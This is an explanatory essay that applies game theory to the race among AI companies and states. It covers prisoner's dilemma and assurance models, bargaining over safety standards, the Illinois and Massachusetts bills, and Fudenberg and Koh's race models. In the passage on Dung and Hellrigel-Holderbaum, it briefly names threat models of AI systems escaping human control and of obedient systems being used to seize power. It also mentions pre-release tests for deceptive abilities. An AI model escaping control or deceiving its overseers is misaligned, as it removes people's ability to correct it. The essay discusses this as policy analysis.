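# Why rival groups fail to agree on AI safety standards and the pace of development

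## The problem and the two games that describe it

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. Many of the people leading this work say it could end in disaster, and some say it is moving too fast. Yet they have not agreed to slow down or to follow common safety rules. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this failure. In the first, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the second, each side would hold back if it could count on its rival to do the same. The remedy depends on which model fits AI, and researchers disagree about that.

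### The exchange at Davos

The heads of two leading AI companies discussed the problem publicly at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates the discussion to 20 January 2026. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Dario Amodei runs its competitor Anthropic. They were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. In the Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could "get this right", and that it would take some coordination. Amodei answered that he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* also quotes him as saying of a slower pace, "I think that would be better for the world." When the moderator remarked that Amodei could just slow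 down, he said no, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed.

Hassabis went further in a separate interview that week. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, meaning a temporary but complete stop, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* Amodei had endorsed a slower pace on the panel, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of such a race, treats the panel and the interview as one event, so he seems to support a conditional pause.

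The agreement Amodei thought so hard to enforce was one with China. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips there, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

There is more than one rivalry. Frontier AI companies, which build systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, compete for customers, researchers and investment. States compete for economic and military power. People who work in AI safety, trying to keep such systems from doing harm, are also divided into camps. Some want development to stop, while others want to work on the most advanced systems because they think safety research requires studying them.

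Rival groups can agree on the facts and the goal but still disagree about what to do. Hassabis and Amodei both expect AGI and take its dangers seriously, though Amodei thinks it could come in one or two years and Hassabis speaks of five to ten. Both would like it to arrive more slowly. But Amodei's first recommendation was to stop the chip sales, Hassabis's was international cooperation, and neither offered to slow his own company in the meantime. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because what a company should do depends on what it expects the others to do, and two people can share every fact and goal without either knowing what the other will do next.

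"Slowing down" can mean two kinds of agreement. A pace agreement limits how fast the parties advance the capabilities of their most powerful systems; a pause is the extreme case. A safety standard is a shared technical rule, such as a test that every model must pass. Hassabis asked for both at Davos, and in July 2026 he proposed a detailed plan for a safety standard. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first voluntarily submit their models to a US-led body up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could enter the American market, wherever it came from.

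A company could fully comply with that rule and still develop its next model as fast as its chips allowed. An agreement on standards becomes an agreement on pace only when the required test is so demanding that no new model can pass it, which amounts to a pause. A standard burdens a fast-moving company less than a limit on its speed does, so rivals may well agree on a standard without agreeing on a limit.

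### Two games

Two companies must each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Each company's payoff measures how good an outcome is for it, counting everything it cares about, including profit, influence and the chance of a catastrophe. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the one that holds back gets 0. The payoff to the one that races determines which game describes the situation.

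| One company's payoff | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the assurance game | 2 |

Suppose first that a company gets 5 if it races alone and 4 if both companies hold back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing too and nothing by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so the company doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both companies race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

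Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. A company that stopped racing by itself would see its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either company could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by racing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) recounts how the psychologist Robyn Dawes stressed that such dilemmas persist even among people who fully understand the harm they are doing together.

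Now suppose a company that races alone gets 3, perhaps because it bears much of the danger itself. A company should still race if its rival races, since it gets 2 instead of 0, but it now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, since it gets 4 instead of 3. This is the assurance game. It has two equilibria, one in which both companies hold back and one in which both race, because in each case neither company gains by changing course alone. Both prefer the first, but they can remain in the second as long as each expects the other to race. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back gets 2 on average from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though both companies would be better off if both held back.

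The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, good evidence that its rival is holding back is enough to make restraint a company's better choice, without any penalty. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the same evidence doesn't help, because a company that is certain of its rival's restraint still gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Someone therefore has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on any company that races while its rival keeps an agreement would cut the 5 to 3 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. The penalty would not be enough by itself, because the companies would still have to come to expect restraint from each other.

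### Which game fits AI

Journalists have mostly described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer described the executives at Davos as trapped in one, since each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the same label in July 2026, on the grounds that any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace development.

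That reason does not show which game the companies are in, because a company that slows down alone gets 0 in both and so would refuse to go first in either. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down. Hassabis was asked about nearly that case, and his answer, taken at face value, describes an assurance game, but it is weak evidence. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, remarked in a passage quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) that this was easy to say, since no one expects all the others to agree. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say it, because it gains most when its rivals believe it and slow down.

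Dasdan makes a fuller case for the prisoner's dilemma in a preliminary working paper. He lists five conditions that together produce what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, a better outcome for all under cooperation, and serious obstacles to enforcement. He finds all five in AI, which he considers harder to govern than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons because civilian and military uses are hard to separate, compliance is hard to check and newcomers can enter cheaply. These are reasons to expect trouble enforcing an agreement, but they do not show that a company or state would gain by breaking one that its rival was keeping. Without that gain, the third condition fails and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. His empirical case is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens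 of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons. But escalation on both sides is also an equilibrium of the assurance game, so we cannot tell which game two rivals are in just from seeing them race.

The most direct challenge to the idea that racing pays comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. Their target is the claim that a state, usually the United States, serves its own interest by racing. They take that claim to rest on four assumptions:

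- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other state is racing or probably will.

They put this view into a table structured like the prisoner's dilemma above, with slightly different numbers, and then revise two of its entries.

| One state's payoff | On the view that states should race | With the dangers of a race counted in | With the winner's advantage in doubt |
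|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a race between the two from 2 to 1. One reason is that hurried development could end in catastrophe in several separate ways. AI systems might escape human control, someone might use obedient systems to seize power, a state that feared losing might start a preventive war, and nuclear deterrence might weaken. Better engineering addresses only the first. The rest call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it, so less safety work gets done at every level of capability. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use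 if its developer would lose too much by stopping.

The second revision lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain much. Dominance might require a large lead, and a rival can keep the lead small by stealing the leading model or by sabotaging or bombing the data centres. Theft is possible because AI companies are, by common estimate, at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a determined state. If AI began to improve itself so quickly that a large lead did open, the leader would be more likely to lose control of its own systems, and then nobody would hold the advantage.

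With both changes made, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, though their own figures support this only narrowly. The first change doesn't alter the type of game, because racing still beats restraint whatever the rival does. The conclusion therefore depends on the second change, which produces a tie when the rival holds back, since a state then gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state still does better by racing. Racing is never worse than restraint and sometimes better, so the case lies on the border between the two games. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider the order of the payoffs, not their size, but the tie is part of that order.

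There is a fair argument for going below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that most of the dangers of a race are present even when only one side is racing, and a lone racer would be exposed to them too. Counting them in full would make this an assurance game. In a footnote, they also raise the possibility that human extinction is much worse for a state than a rival's dominance. If so, and if a race between two states made extinction sufficiently more likely than a race by one, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that races, and neither game would apply.

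One objection to holding back is that a rival may race anyway, in which case most of the danger remains and the rival gets the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain of this. They deny that anyone can be certain, and they argue that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too. The table assumes that neither side's choice can affect the other's, but real rivals watch each other, which makes this reply more persuasive. In 2025 they also argued that states were not yet racing to AGI, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries. That evidence does not apply to companies. Axios calls private spending on AI the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and a company that expects to lose its customers and investors by slowing down may find racing worthwhile where a state would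 not.

Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to think that each camp may be right at a different stage of development. In their model, two firms advance a technology. A firm's profits rise with its lead, but each advance by the leading firm raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. While that risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Once the risk is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops and continue if its rival continues, as in the assurance game. The firms can therefore move from the first game to the second as their technology grows more dangerous, and an agreement that would have needed penalties early on might later need only each firm's confidence that the other will stop.

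In the model, both firms know how large the risk is. Real companies have to estimate it, and their estimates differ. Suppose one company thinks the danger is small and values racing alone at 5, while its rival thinks the danger is large and values racing alone at 3. The first company races whatever its rival does. If the second knows this, it expects 2 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it races too, although it would have kept any agreement that the first had kept. It would also race if it wrongly believed that the first company valued racing alone at 5.

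## Why agreement on the dangers does not settle the pace or the standard

Two groups can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about how fast to develop it, because each also has to weigh what it would lose by waiting. Even if every group prefers a common safety standard to none, each may hold out for the version that suits it best.

### One estimate of the danger, two decisions

Suppose two groups agree that AI, developed at its present speed, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a year's delay spent on safety work would cut the chance to 5%. Both value the catastrophe at minus 100, so the delay would cut each group's expected loss from 10 to 5.

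The first group estimates the harm from the delay at 3, mostly because the benefits of AI would arrive a year late. It decides to wait, which leaves it 2 better off. The second group fears that a worse rival would use the year to win, so it estimates the harm at 8. It continues development because waiting would leave it 3 worse off. Neither group has misjudged the danger, and discussing it further would not bring their decisions any closer.

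A group gains by waiting when the fall in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the badness of the catastrophe, exceeds the loss from delay. The second group would therefore change its mind if it learned that a year's work could bring the chance below 2%, or if it came to value catastrophe at worse than minus 160. It might also change its mind without learning anything about the danger. Suppose that 3 of the 8 it expects to lose from delay comes from late benefits, as for the first group, and the other 5 comes from the risk that the rival wins. The group thinks a year's delay would raise the rival's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and it counts such a win as a loss of 25. If the rival had to wait too, the loss of 5 would disappear and both groups would choose the delay.

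How bad a delay seems to a group depends partly on what it expects from AI. A group that expects AI to cure common diseases soon will count a year's delay in lives lost, while one that expects mainly better office software will not. Position in the race also matters, because a pause may let laggards catch up, which hurts the leader and helps the others. So does a group's opinion of its rivals, whether it is based on their values, their government or plain hostility.

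Confidence in one's own care is harder to spot, because rivals who each consider themselves safer can still agree on the overall risk. A company may think the chance of catastrophe is 4% if it builds the technology first and 16% if its rival does. If each is equally likely to be first, the company's overall estimate is 10%. The rival may make the same judgement in reverse and also arrive at 10%. Both would then sign a statement that the risk is 10%, but each would believe that stepping aside alone would raise it to 16%, because the other would be certain to win.

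These differences showed in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies said within days of one another that development should slow down. In an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected safety measures to have significant drawbacks but thought slower progress was well worth them. The White House, which does not want the United States to lose its edge over China, sees greater drawbacks in slowing down. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would decide how fast everyone may develop AI. His stated concern was the concentration of power, but a company behind the leaders also has a commercial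 reason to oppose a speed limit set by them.

Amodei ranked the agreements that rival governments might reach by feasibility. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Shared tests before release would be harder, a limit on how fast AI systems can build better versions of themselves harder still, and a general slowdown or pause hardest. Agreements generally rank lower the more advantage each side would have to give up, even where both fear the same catastrophe.

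### Agreeing on a rule when each side prefers its own

Shared tests come low on that scale, but someone has to write them. Two companies might have to choose between rule A, which suits the first, and rule B, which suits the second. Both would like a common rule, perhaps because customers and regulators would trust it, and neither benefits if they adopt different rules.

| | The rival adopts rule A | The rival adopts rule B |
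|---|---|---|
| The first company adopts rule A | 3 to the first, 2 to the rival | 0 to each |
| The first company adopts rule B | 0 to each | 2 to the first, 3 to the rival |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about what to do. Agreement on either rule is an equilibrium, because a company that abandoned the rule on its own would see its payoff drop to 0, so neither cheating nor mistrust is a problem. But unlike the sides in an assurance game, the two companies prefer different equilibria. Even if they fully trust each other to keep an agreement, they still have to decide which rule to adopt.

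In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argued that almost every case of international cooperation contains two problems. States first have to bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then they have to enforce it against the temptation to cheat. Scholars had long asked which simple game fitted a given case, and Fearon thought this overlooked the bargaining. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, describes only the enforcement. A debate about whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game also skips the bargaining, because both games offer just one way to cooperate.

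In practice this bargaining often turns into a war of attrition. Each side holds out for its preferred rule, and both suffer from having no rule until one gives in. Economists have used this model to study standards committees, in which companies negotiate over, for example, a shared format for their products. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared such a committee with a market in which one company commits to a design and hopes the others follow. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which companies negotiate but may also commit to a design before they agree, does better still.

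The more the companies care about the future, the longer they can take to agree. Suppose they receive the payoffs in the table every year once they agree, and nothing until then. A company that holds out for another year gives up the 2 it could have had by conceding, but its rival may concede first, which would bring it 3 a year instead of 2 from then on. If it discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, that permanent extra 1 is worth 1/*r* today. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, the expected gain from holding out equals the loss, so the rival's yearly rate of conceding multiplied by 1/*r* equals 2. Each side therefore concedes at a rate of 2*r* a year. Their combined rate is 4*r*, so the average wait is 1/(4*r*) years. That is two and a half years at a discount rate of 10% and five years at 5%.

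Holding out also uses up whatever the winner gains. Because each company is indifferent between holding out and conceding, it can expect no more on average than the 2 a year it would get by conceding on the first day. Tossing a coin on the first day would give each an average of 2.5. Unlike a coin toss, a contest may favor better proposals, if their sponsors hold out longer. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) found that an immediate random choice may do better or worse than a war of attrition, depending on the case. A neutral outsider who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better.

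### Why a long future cuts both ways

Fearon's main result, contrary to a common belief about cooperation, is that the more durable an agreement is, the harder both sides bargain over its terms. A long future does help with enforcement, because a side that cheats gains only until the other notices and then loses the benefits of cooperation for years. Quick detection helps for the same reason. But a long future also makes the better deal worth more, since the winner will enjoy it for longer, and it makes a year of waiting matter less.

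Long delays are possible in his model but not certain. In his example, getting one's way is worth 20% more than giving in, and states discount the future at 10% a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year 63% of the time, and in faster equilibria one side may concede at once. He also assumes that only two deals are available, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise. Models that allow compromise offers typically predict immediate agreement when each side knows exactly what the other would accept. Delay can return if they don't know, because a side can hold out to show that it can live without a deal.

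The historical evidence favours Fearon. Studies of trade, arms and economic talks found that governments argued mainly over who should make the concessions, and much less over whether the other side would cheat. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for instance, found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. But as Fearon himself points out, governments that expect cheating have no reason to negotiate seriously. They may sign something vague or not meet at all, so scholars who study negotiations rarely see the cases in which enforcement was the obstacle. A lack of serious talks about the pace of AI could therefore mean that the parties think no agreement is enforceable, so it doesn't show that they merely can't agree on terms.

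Rival groups disagree about how long the AI race will last. A company that expects it to end within two years has little to lose later by cheating now, so a pace agreement would be hard to enforce against it. It also has less reason to spend those two years haggling, unless the terms would decide who leads afterwards. Based on Fearon's model, one practical response is to make the rule temporary. If an agreement covers only the next generation of models, the side that gives way loses less, and both sides lose a larger share of the agreement's benefit with each month of delay.

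### Commercial stakes and internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a good case for studying how much bargaining alone delays agreement. Its volunteer committees write many of the internet's technical standards. A company that ignores one of these standards mostly harms its own product, so the standards need little policing, and fear of cheating is unlikely to explain delays in adopting them. The IETF also publishes its drafts and its committees' email discussions. During the 1990s, it changed from a largely academic community into one where companies had money at stake.

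In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe used those records to study why the IETF slowed down between 1993 and 2003. He linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from a standard. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on a committee's mailing list whose email addresses ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He reasoned that when more companies took part, the technology was closer to the market and each company had more at stake in its own design.

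A committee with many companies might also be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology or an overworked chair. To account for these, Simcoe compared the standards with other documents the same committees publish, which offer information or describe experiments but are not endorsed as standards. These documents go through the same review, but nobody has much to gain by blocking them. If commercial participation slowed only the standards, conflict over the outcome was the likely cause.

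According to Simcoe's draft of June 2010, that is roughly what happened. Standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to last revision, while the other documents took 595. Each percentage point of commercial participation lengthened the time to consensus on a standard by 7.8 days relative to the other documents. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months for a typical standard.

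The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same committee, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for the possibility that authors turned controversial standards into unendorsed documents. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications that people use, where companies were inventing products quickly, and small or absent for the basic rules that route data. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, again relative to the comparison documents. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having little to trade. Unlike a large company, a university researcher usually can't license a patent or give way on another standard in return for support.

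This is good evidence that rivals with more at stake take longer to agree, even when nobody is likely to cheat. But the evidence is observational, and the share of company addresses is an indirect measure of conflict. Some of the delay may have been useful, because in Simcoe's model a committee can be right to wait for a better design. The eight months also can't be applied to AI, because companies adopt an internet standard so that their products work together, while an AI company can sell a model whether or not its rivals run the same safety tests. An AI company therefore loses less by having no common rule and can hold out for longer.

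### The Massachusetts bill

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an AI safety law in Illinois, then disagreed over one in another state. According to press coverage reposted by SoylentNews, the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring the largest AI companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent review every year. Anthropic's representative said the bill matched testing that leading companies already did voluntarily, and OpenAI wanted other states to pass similar laws.

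In July the Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois, in provisions attached to an economic development bill. Ryan (2026) explained in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. The Massachusetts bill includes a similar yearly check, but would also have outside organisations judge at least every 120 days how dangerous the most advanced models are, whatever the company's guidelines say. They would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, though the state could not use them to stop development.

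Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." It has argued that states should regulate more strictly as long as there is no federal standard. OpenAI opposed the reviews because, it said, they would delay cybersecurity models that might protect people from the attacks the lawmakers feared, and because it wanted states to adopt a uniform rule modelled on the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google sided with OpenAI.

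OpenAI's first reason has the same form as the delay example. OpenAI claims that waiting for a review has downsides, including a loss of safety, without denying that advanced models could cause a catastrophe. Although the bill sets a standard rather than a limit on pace, frequent reviews can slow releases, so a company that cares about its pace has reason to resist a demanding standard too.

The second reason comes from the bargaining over rules. Uniform rules help a company that operates in every state, but Massachusetts and Illinois would also have uniform rules if Illinois adopted the Massachusetts one. An appeal to uniformity favours whichever rule is already law, which in this case was the Illinois rule that OpenAI preferred. Illinois had in effect moved first, like the company in Farrell and Saloner's model that commits itself and hopes others follow.

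The simple game fits the two companies fairly well. Both backed the Illinois law, so both seem to prefer a weaker common rule to none, and they differ over whether to go beyond it. The game fits others less well. SoylentNews also quotes the head of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple. The group opposed even the Illinois bill, arguing that it would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". A company that shares this view may prefer no rule to either of the two on offer. Public statements are also imperfect evidence of what companies want, because a negotiator gains by overstating the harm an unwelcome rule would do.

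Unlike the members of a standards committee, the companies do not have to agree before a rule can take effect, because legislators can impose one. Legislators therefore have a role somewhat like that of Farrell and Simcoe's deadlock-breaker, although they have interests of their own. The governor, Maura Healey, was trying to attract AI companies to the state and had left the safety provisions out of her original proposal. When Ryan reported on the dispute on 20 August, neither she nor the state House had accepted them, so the Senate's vote had not settled the matter. The end of July, once the deadline for major legislation, had also passed. But Healy (2026) reported in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions after that date on bills that the two chambers are still reconciling.

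By September the bargaining had also moved to Washington. Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill among a few congressional offices. A federal law could override what the states had passed, so its terms mattered more than those of any state bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that Congress should override state laws only with "a very strong federal standard". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quoted him and replied that the draft was not such a standard. Cimino said Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators, who would carry out the reviews in Massachusetts.

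## When racing is the best reply to a rival

A company that has accepted an agreement still has to decide whether to keep it, which depends on what it would gain by racing while its rival holds back. The payoffs of 5 and 3 in the two simple games were assumptions, but economists have built models that derive such payoffs from profits and the danger of disaster. Researchers have also tested how people, and later AI systems, behave in a simple race.

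### A race past the safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (24 September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. A firm in this model can change its speed at any time, unlike in their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is full speed. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds 1. Safety research and public institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. Their progress raises the safety threshold, the highest capability that is free of danger. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment. It would permanently end both firms' profits, even if one had stayed below the threshold.

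If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, the firm earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. Its own progress raises its profits at the rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β, so if both advance at full speed, both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β.

The risk of disaster is zero while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is a distance D above it, the risk per year is λ₀ + φ(D), where λ₀ is a jump at the threshold and φ(D) is an extra risk that may grow with D. In the simplest case, φ is zero and the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the risk at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

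Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. They can pace together, advancing at speed *g* and staying safe, or they can race together at full speed. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at the full α − β but they run the risk λ. A firm that discounts future profits at a rate *r* therefore values the two paths, in multiples of its current yearly profit, at

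- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) for joint pacing
- 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) for joint racing.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by pacing.

Suppose safety advances at half the top speed of development, so *g* is 0.5. Suppose also that a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 20%, so α − β is 0.1. Joint pacing is then better for the firms if the risk is at least 0.5 × 0.1, or 5% a year. With a discount rate of 15%, the values are as follows.

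| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

If the risk of disaster is 3% a year, neither firm would keep an agreement to pace, because each could secure a payoff of at least 12.5 by racing, whatever the other did. Both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. A 3% annual risk adds up to a 45% chance of disaster within 20 years, but the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted the harm to society.

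At a risk of 10%, the firms are in something close to an assurance game. If both are pacing and one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so the first firm ends up with more risk and hardly any lead. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium, but so is racing. If a rival races whatever happens, a firm that is level with it can't reduce the risk by slowing down, because the risk depends on the more capable firm. A firm that is ahead could avoid the risk λ by pacing until its rival caught up, but it would give up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. In the example, that growth is 15% a year, which is more than the 10% risk, so the leader keeps racing.

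Slowing down costs a firm 5% when its rival also slows down and 15% when it doesn't. The difference arises because the rival's progress reduces the firm's profits by 20% a year. In general, firms can be stuck in a race that both would rather avoid over a range of risks (1 − *g*)β wide, which grows as a rival's progress does more commercial damage. A company that also feared its rival's victory for other reasons, as in models of enmity, would have even more reason to race.

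In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the leader would give up only about 1.5% of the value of its future profits by slowing down alone, but a firm that cares only about profit still won't do it. The leader is exactly at the threshold, with a rival close behind that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races, its future profits are worth 0.3396 times its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

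Above 15% in the example, a leader prefers to slow down even if its rival keeps racing, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. This result depends on a strict definition of equilibrium, which requires a strategy to be the best choice from every position the firms could reach, including those in which one leads. Two firms that are exactly level and both racing will still keep racing, because neither can reduce the risk alone. In a version of the model with delayed information, Fudenberg and Koh find that joint racing is always an equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

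Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms may have gone too far to begin it. Suppose two evenly matched firms at a risk of 10% are already past the threshold. They could pause until safety caught up, but meanwhile they would earn less and remain in danger. With the numbers above, they pause only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed progress past the threshold, which means a pause of up to 3.2 years. If they are further past it, they keep racing, even though pacing would have suited both if they had started in time.

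Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that for some values of risk and profit, including the example at 10%, the firms can sustain an arrangement in which they take turns developing past the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each tolerates the other's turn to get its own. So companies that have learned to trust each other might use that trust to share the profits of a dangerous technology.

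Faster safety research favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, pacing becomes worthwhile at a risk of 2% instead of 5%, and a leader slows down alone at 6% instead of 15%. But the model assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety research requires the most advanced systems, as one camp in AI safety believes, slower development would also lower *g*, and pacing would be worthwhile only at a higher risk. The model also assumes, as *Racing to Ruin* does, that the firms know exactly how large the risk is.

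### The delay before a rival notices

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a lag of length L. A new model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag has passed.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − *g*)L by the time the rival notices, where *g* is the paced speed as a fraction of full speed and L is the lag before detection. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are now at full speed. The cheat keeps its extra profits until disaster strikes. The threat of a race still deters cheating if the lag is short enough, because the lead is then small.

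The longest lag at which pacing holds depends on the risk. With the example's numbers, it is 5.8 years at a risk of 10%, one year at 6%, and six months at 5.5%. Below 5%, pacing fails at any lag because the firms would rather race anyway. At 15% or more, it holds at any lag. These times depend heavily on how fast profits respond to progress. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3 in their illustrations. With those values, the longest lag is only about three months if time is in years and the risk is constant and midway between the two cutoffs.

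When the lag in seeing a rival's progress is too long, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would break an agreement to pace. They are then in something like a prisoner's dilemma. If they could see each other's work, the same firms, with the same profits and dangers, would be in an assurance game. A firm can therefore benefit from giving up its own secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) that would shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal progress.

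### When the danger falls on the careless developer

In an earlier model of the race, the developer who skips safety precautions bears the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, simulates a population of developers who meet in pairs and compete for a prize. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and advance *s* times as fast. A developer who always skips them has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its gains. The probability is proportionally lower for one who skips them only some of the time. Developers tend to copy whoever is earning more, so more profitable behaviour spreads.

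In a short race, the prize outweighs any income along the way. Two developers share it equally if both are careful or both are careless, but careless developers reach it *s* times as fast, and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Both therefore do better when both are careful than when both are careless if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

Carefulness still may not spread, because it tends to win out only if it does better than carelessness against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer gets half the prize from a careful rival and nothing from a careless one, or a quarter on average. A careless developer gets the whole prize from a careful rival and half from a careless one, or three quarters on average, multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*), where *s* is its speed and *p* is its risk. Carefulness therefore tends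 to win out when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If careless development is 1.5 times as fast as careful development, these limits are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call for regulation only between them, where developers would all do better by being careful but become careless anyway. Above 78%, developers become careful without regulation. Below 33%, they do better if they are all careless, and Han and colleagues argue that rules against carelessness would only hold back useful innovation.

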